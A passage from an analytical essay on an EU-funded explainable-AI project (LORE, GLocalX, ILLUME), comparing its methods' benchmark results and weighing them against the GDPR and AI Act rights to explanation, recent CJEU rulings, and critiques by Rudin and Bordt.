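Neither paper contributes to LORE's rules or to how they are merged. The project's counterfactuals are not causal claims either. State and colleagues call theirs "contrastive" so that they are not mistaken for causal claims. Users of their tool, REASONX, can enter a known dependency between features by hand, but the tool does not discover any. The final report mentions a causal interpretation of rules among the project's research activities, but none of the four types of explanation it presents as results is causal.

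### The platform and the missing records

The project released its methods in a software library, XAI-Lib. According to CORDIS, the library powers a "watchdog" platform where researchers can compare explanation algorithms using quantitative measures. The group had already made a broad comparison of this kind in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), which tested widely used methods for tables, images and text.

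In the preprint, Pedreschi and colleagues originally used "watchdog" in a different sense, to mean platforms where people subject to automated decisions would share their records, with privacy protection, until there was enough evidence to expose how a company profiled them. There is no evidence that anyone ever collected these records. The final report describes no campaign, participants or resulting dataset, and no title in the publication list refers to such a collection.

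This omission matters more than the others for outside auditors, because LORE, ABELE and the other methods all rely on querying the black box. A bank's customers cannot usually send its scoring system thousands of invented applications. Contributing records was their realistic option, and the project did not test it.

### ILLUME reverses the order

*Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) introduced ILLUME, a method that the final report presents as the project's last step and a "paradigm shift". CORDIS calls the approach "global-to-local", the reverse of the order proposed in 2019. ILLUME trains one surrogate for all cases and adapts it to each, whereas LORE trains a new one for every case.

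First, a neural network learns from a dataset and the black box's outputs. For any case *x*, it produces a table of weights *W* specific to that case. These weights turn the original features into a new set of numbers, *z*, each a weighted sum of those features. The network is trained to give similar cases similar weights, and to place cases close together in the new space if they have similar features and similar outcomes. ILLUME then fits one simple surrogate to all the cases in that space.

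If the surrogate is a logistic regression, it has one fixed weight β*ᵣ* for each new dimension *r*. The importance of an original feature *j* for a particular case is

ψ*ⱼ* = Σ*ᵣ* β*ᵣ* *W*ⱼ*ᵣ*.

Suppose that a model uses two features, income and debt, and that the new space has two dimensions with global weights β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −2. For one applicant, the network gives income the weights 0.6 and 0.2 in the two dimensions, and debt the weights 0.1 and 0.5. Then

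- importance of income = 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2
- importance of debt = 1 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.9

If her income is 2 and her debt 1, in standardised units, her new coordinates are *z*₁ = 1.3 and *z*₂ = 0.9. The surrogate's score, without its constant term, is 1.3 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.5. The importances give the same score, 0.2 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5. For another applicant, the network might give income the weights 0.8 and 0.1, and debt 0.2 and 0.3. The global weights would stay the same, but income would have an importance of 0.6 and debt −0.4.

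The surrogate can also be a decision tree, in which case ILLUME converts its thresholds into ranges for the original features. It calculates each range as if the other features stayed fixed. For example, if the tree requires income plus debt to be at most 3 and an applicant has 1 of each, the resulting rule allows up to 2 of each. Someone with 2 of each satisfies the rule but fails the tree's condition, because the sum is 4.

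With 16 features, ILLUME took about 8.5 seconds to train and then about 5 milliseconds to calculate the importances for a case, whereas the revised LORE needs minutes for each explanation.

### What the comparison with LORE measured

Piaggesi and colleagues compared several rule-based methods on 18 real datasets, with three kinds of boosted tree ensembles as black boxes. The linear variant in the table uses the same weights *W* for every case. The plain global tree learns directly from the original features.

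| Method | Robustness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| ILLUME with a tree | 0.505 | 0.658 |
| Linear variant | 0.672 | 0.626 |
| Plain global tree | 0.439 | 0.605 |
| Anchors | 0.221 | 0.600 |
| LORE | 0.225 | 0.500 |

Robustness measures whether neighbouring cases receive similar explanations. For each case, the researchers took its nearest neighbours with the same outcome, found the one whose explanation differed most, and scored how similar the two explanations were. They averaged these scores over neighbourhoods of one to 20 cases. Faithfulness is the rank correlation, across pairs of cases in the dataset, between how far apart their explanations are and how far apart the black box's predictions are. Bodria and colleagues had used "faithfulness" for a different test, which removes features marked as important in an explanation and checks whether the model's performance drops.

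Neither score measures fidelity, which is how accurately the rules describe the black box. Raising every threshold in every rule by the same amount would make the rules misdescribe the black box, but the distances between rules would not change, so both scores would stay the same. An explainer that gave everyone the same rule would even be perfectly robust.

Fidelity is a weak point for ILLUME. In tests on artificial rule-based classifiers, its surrogate tree matched the classifier's outcome in only 70 to 74 per cent of cases. When the two disagree, ILLUME adjusts the explanation using the nearest case on which they agree. This guarantees an explanation consistent with the outcome, but in more than a quarter of the test cases the explanation was based partly on a different case. The plain tree recovered the true rules best in these tests, which Piaggesi and colleagues expected because the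 classifiers were based on trees.

The linear variant's results also raise doubts about how much the case-by-case weights help when the output is a rule. The weights increased faithfulness by 0.03 and lowered robustness by 0.17, although the linear variant was more sensitive to its settings. The weights helped much more clearly with feature importances, where ILLUME scored 0.96 for robustness and 0.66 for faithfulness, against 0.49 and 0.50 for the linear variant.

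The comparison most damaging to the local-first claim is between LORE and the plain global tree, which did better on both measures without using any neighbourhood. A global tree has an advantage in robustness, since all cases that end in the same leaf get the same rule. But merging depends on H3, the assumption that similar cases have similar explanations, and LORE's low score suggests that explanations made separately often differ more than the cases do. The results do not count against H2, because a local tree can fit the black box well around one applicant and still differ considerably from the tree for a similar applicant. State and colleagues' figures also mostly favour local trees on fidelity. Piaggesi and colleagues did not include GLocalX, so they did not test whether merging repairs the inconsistency.

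ILLUME does not replace GLocalX. People cannot read ILLUME's global surrogate as an account of the whole system, because *z*₁ is a different mixture of income and debt for each applicant. Only the local explanations are readable. The group also kept working on merging, and in 2024 published FLocalX, a version of GLocalX with fuzzy rules.

ILLUME is also limited to tabular data, or other data whose features already mean something to people. The ERC is funding its further development through a Proof of Concept grant, which is for putting the results of earlier ERC projects to use. According to CORDIS, the researchers plan to apply ILLUME to pharmacology and cancer research, give it a conversational interface and extend it to genetic data, time series and images. The project description lists no results yet. For images, the researchers will have to deal with the fact that the importance of a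 single pixel explains very little, a problem ABELE avoided by showing pictures.

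## Do such explanations satisfy the law and make anyone accountable?

In the 2019 paper, Pedreschi and colleagues give a legal reason for their technical programme. They say the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Without technology that can produce explanations, they argue, this right will remain a "dead letter" or will "just outlaw many opaque AI systems". At the time, lawyers disagreed about whether the right existed.

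### The dispute over the GDPR

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR set out what an organisation must tell people about its use of their data. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects the data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. For automated decisions that Article 22 covers, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person.

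Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and guides interpretation but is not binding.

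In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi used this gap to argue that the GDPR contains no right to explanation. In their view, Articles 13 to 15 entitled people only to a general description of how a system works, since a notice issued when data are collected cannot explain a decision made later. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued the opposite that year. They read the articles together and in light of their purpose, and derived a "right to legibility", meaning that people must be able to understand the data and reasoning used to judge them.

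Pedreschi and colleagues do not mention this disagreement. Their preprint cites Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi among the sources for its "dead letter" sentence, although their article's title denies that the right exists. The conference paper drops that reference but keeps the one to Malgieri and Comandé.

### What the courts decided

The first important case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. If that was right, neither the lender nor SCHUFA owed the applicant a proper explanation, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA had not made the decision.

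In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, the Court relied on the German court's account of how much weight lenders gave these scores. A lender that treats a score as a minor consideration may therefore fall outside the ruling.

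The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator, relying on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, refused a customer known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this information was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already complied.

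The CJEU's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* largely settled the academic dispute in favour of Malgieri and Comandé. The Court used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15 and found "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand.

Pedreschi and colleagues were therefore correct that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, but there were more possibilities than the two they presented, a right with no effect or a ban on opaque models. The judgment does not prohibit opaque models, but under it complexity never excuses a company from explaining. A company that cannot explain its model must find a way to do so or use a simpler one. CK lacked an explanation because the agency claimed that its method was a trade secret, not because the technology was missing, and more than five years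 passed between the Austrian ruling and the CJEU's judgment.

### Would LORE's explanations be enough?

The judgment makes several demands against which one can check LORE's rules and counterfactual rules.

A company cannot meet its obligation by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. LORE's rule for the clerk in the earlier example, with its three simple conditions on age, job and income, easily passes this test. The rule also resembles part of what the Vienna court's expert asked for, which was that CK receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

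The CJEU also suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual rule. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017, and the preprint cites their article for the idea. But the explanation has to be true, and the counterfactuals from the first version of LORE often were not. The revised version suits this purpose much better because it checks each concrete case against the black box. A company with access to its own model can always make this check.

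LORE less easily meets the requirement to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". Its rule describes the surrogate tree, which may reach the same outcome as the black box for a different reason. The person must also be able to understand which of their data the company used, but the rule lists only the features on one path through the tree. A company could add a list of the data it used, but the judgment does not settle whether a surrogate's rule counts as the logic actually applied.

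Counterfactuals also serve a different purpose from contesting a decision, which the Court emphasised. They show people how to get a better result next time, but someone contesting a decision needs to know whether its grounds were wrong or unfair. The revised LORE can leave fixed features out of its counterfactuals, so a woman whom a model rejected partly because of her sex might receive only advice about her income. Her sex could still appear in the rule for the original decision, so a company should supply that rule along with the counterfactuals.

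The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that objects to disclosing information because it would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must now give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person requesting it may see. One rule from LORE reveals little about a model, but GLocalX shows how someone could combine many such rules to imitate the whole model, so companies may well claim trade secrecy.

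### The AI Act and the proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to explanation. It applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk systems includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

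*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide by Agent Liability EU, says that the duty to explain falls on the organisation using the system and applies even if a human makes the final decision. This is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. LORE could provide only part of this explanation, because it describes the model's output and not what a loan officer did with it.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act without changing Article 86 or this date, but it postponed the main rules for the high-risk systems concerned to 2 December 2027. Article 86 relies on some of those rules, including the classification of systems as high-risk and the information that developers must give to users. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption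 lets a bank keep an old scoring model indefinitely without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The GDPR right does not depend on these dates.

The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal would replace Article 22's general ban on solely automated decisions with more permissive rules and further restrict what companies must tell people. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise among member states in the Council appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026),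 the Council's text was still narrower than the Commission's in June 2026, when the proposal was moving to Parliament. Article 22 had not changed by then.

### Who can examine the system?

Pedreschi and colleagues expected explanations to satisfy the law and also to help companies find errors before release and manage their liability, help auditors find bias, and help people challenge decisions. One of the preprint's examples is an image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A manufacturer that discovers such a shortcut can fix it before anyone is harmed. If it releases the product anyway, the explanation is evidence that it knew about the flaw.

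Comparing a system's results with those of others can also reveal such problems. Another of the preprint's examples is a study of 500,000 credit records, in which 29 per cent of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between American credit bureaus. Comparing the scores was enough to show that something was wrong. An explanation of one bureau's score would not have revealed the disagreement, though it might have helped to find its cause.

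An outsider needs access to the model to use LORE, because one explanation can take thousands of queries and a rejected customer has only a single decision. Article 15 entitles her to an explanation from the company but not to test its model. The expert in the Vienna case had proposed a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, which is closer to what an outside auditor needs. Under the CJEU's ruling, such data about third parties go first to the authority or court, which may then disclose all or part of them.

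Data protection authorities are in a stronger position because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need for their tasks. An authority could use this power to seek the query access that LORE requires. The AI Act now also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. But this power mainly covers systems built on a company's own general-purpose models and systems of very large platforms, so it would not normally cover a bank's credit model.

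Even unlimited queries may not be enough if the decision depends on a feature the person never supplied. The preprint proposes adding background data. In its example, combining public statistics with a rule that denies free delivery to postcode c produces a rule about minority neighbourhoods.

The new rule does not follow from the postcode rule and the statistics alone. Suppose a city has ten minority neighbourhoods of equal size and postcode c covers one of them. The auditor then knows only that the new rule holds for at least 10 per cent of people in such neighbourhoods. If the postcode covered eight of them, the figure would be at least 80 per cent. The preprint therefore proposes putting bounds on the new rule's confidence, the share of the people it covers who get the stated outcome. Even a high figure would show only that the policy affects minority neighbourhoods, not that the retailer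 used ethnicity to choose them.

Background data would not have solved the case of Giannotti's friend, because no public statistics list the debts of a house's former owner. He could ask which of his own data the bank had used and learn that his address was among them. But the debts are another person's data, so the bank could object to disclosing them, and an authority or court would have to decide. He still has a better chance of finding the reason through the law than by querying the model.

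### Should anyone explain a black box at all?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to build interpretable models instead. She argued that a surrogate must sometimes be wrong, because a perfectly faithful one would be equivalent to the original model, and the original would then be unnecessary. A surrogate can also reach the same outcomes as the original while using different features.

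Her example was the American reoffending score COMPAS, which the preprint also discusses. ProPublica journalists had fitted a simple model to the scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might instead depend on age and criminal history in a way the simple model could not represent. She also pointed out that a few readable rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. When such a model exists, she saw no good reason to use a black box for decisions about people's freedom.

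The Pisa group measures fidelity, which shows how often an explanation fails but not whether its reasons match the model's. If everyone in postcode c in the test data belongs to a minority, a rule about postcode and a rule about ethnicity have the same fidelity. LORE can sometimes distinguish the two rules because it creates artificial cases in which postcode and ethnicity vary separately, but only if both are inputs to the model.

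Setzu and colleagues suggest that GLocalX's rules could replace the black box. This would fully answer Rudin's concern about unfaithful explanations, since the rules would then be the model. But in suggesting it they also concede her main point, because if a short list of rules is good enough to make the decisions, a developer can train one directly. In the group's own tests, a small decision tree was more accurate than GLocalX.

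The project later worked on interpretable models. Its publications in CORDIS include *Generative Model for Decision Trees* and *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, both from 2024. The second concerns models that pass uncertain or possibly unfair cases to people. The final report now treats "designing white boxes" as one of the field's two main approaches, although all four types of explanation it presents as results are post-hoc, meaning they are added to a model after training.

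This work is useful to developers, who can choose what kind of model to build, but not to an auditor examining a bank's existing black box. Rudin's argument gives lawmakers a reason to require interpretable models, but until they do, someone has to examine the opaque ones already in use. Post-hoc explanations are easier to defend as a way to find problems to investigate than as a statement of why a decision was made.

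### When the explainer has something to hide

In 2022 Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues raised a different objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. It concerns cases where the company explaining a decision and the person receiving the explanation have opposing interests. Different methods, or different settings of the same method, can give different explanations for one decision, and usually nobody can establish which is correct. The company can therefore choose the explanation that suits it best.

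The first version of LORE gave explanations that varied from run to run, so a bank could run it ten times and send the customer the least embarrassing rule. The revised version varies less, but the bank still chooses the settings and could use LIME instead. Reporting fidelity would not stop the bank from picking the explanation that suits it, because several explanations can have equally high fidelity and the bank would measure it itself.

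An interpretable model leaves much less room to choose an explanation, since its rules are the actual reasons for the decision. The customer still has to trust that the bank uses the model it shows her. The Vienna court worried about this because CK's good score did not fit the refusal. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the discrepancy, but it did not give CK a general right to test whether an explanation is true.

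The objection has less force when an independent auditor runs the method, but access is hardest to get in that situation, which Pedreschi and colleagues call black box explanation. Banks have the access LORE needs but also a motive to choose an explanation that favours them, while their customers have no reason to favour the bank but lack access. The most promising user of the group's methods is a supervisory authority that can query the model and chooses the method and settings itself. The project's records describe no audit of this kind.

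### The project's own work on law and privacy

The 2019 paper promised to examine whether its explanations helped to realise the GDPR's right to explanation. The project's final report does not mention the GDPR. It says the project worked with legal and ethical experts and helped establish requirements for explainable systems under the AI Act, but does not specify them. Guidotti, Malgieri (the lawyer who had defended the right to legibility) and many others co-wrote a 2024 manifesto on the field's open problems.

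Some of the project's other papers deal more directly with accountability. *FairLens* (2021), listed in CORDIS, is about auditing black-box systems that support clinical decisions, and *FairShades* (2021) is about auditing software that detects abusive language. A 2023 paper works through an ethical impact assessment using an imaginary business that sells life insurance to Titanic passengers.

Francesca Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti published two papers in 2022 on the privacy risks of global explanations. A rule can expose someone if it covers very few people. For example, if only one customer in a small town is a 61-year-old dentist with three loans, a published rule about such customers may reveal that the bank has her data and how it rated her. GLocalX can reduce this risk by using artificial records instead of real ones, with a small loss of fidelity. Some risk remains because the black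 box that labels the artificial records may have memorised details of real people.
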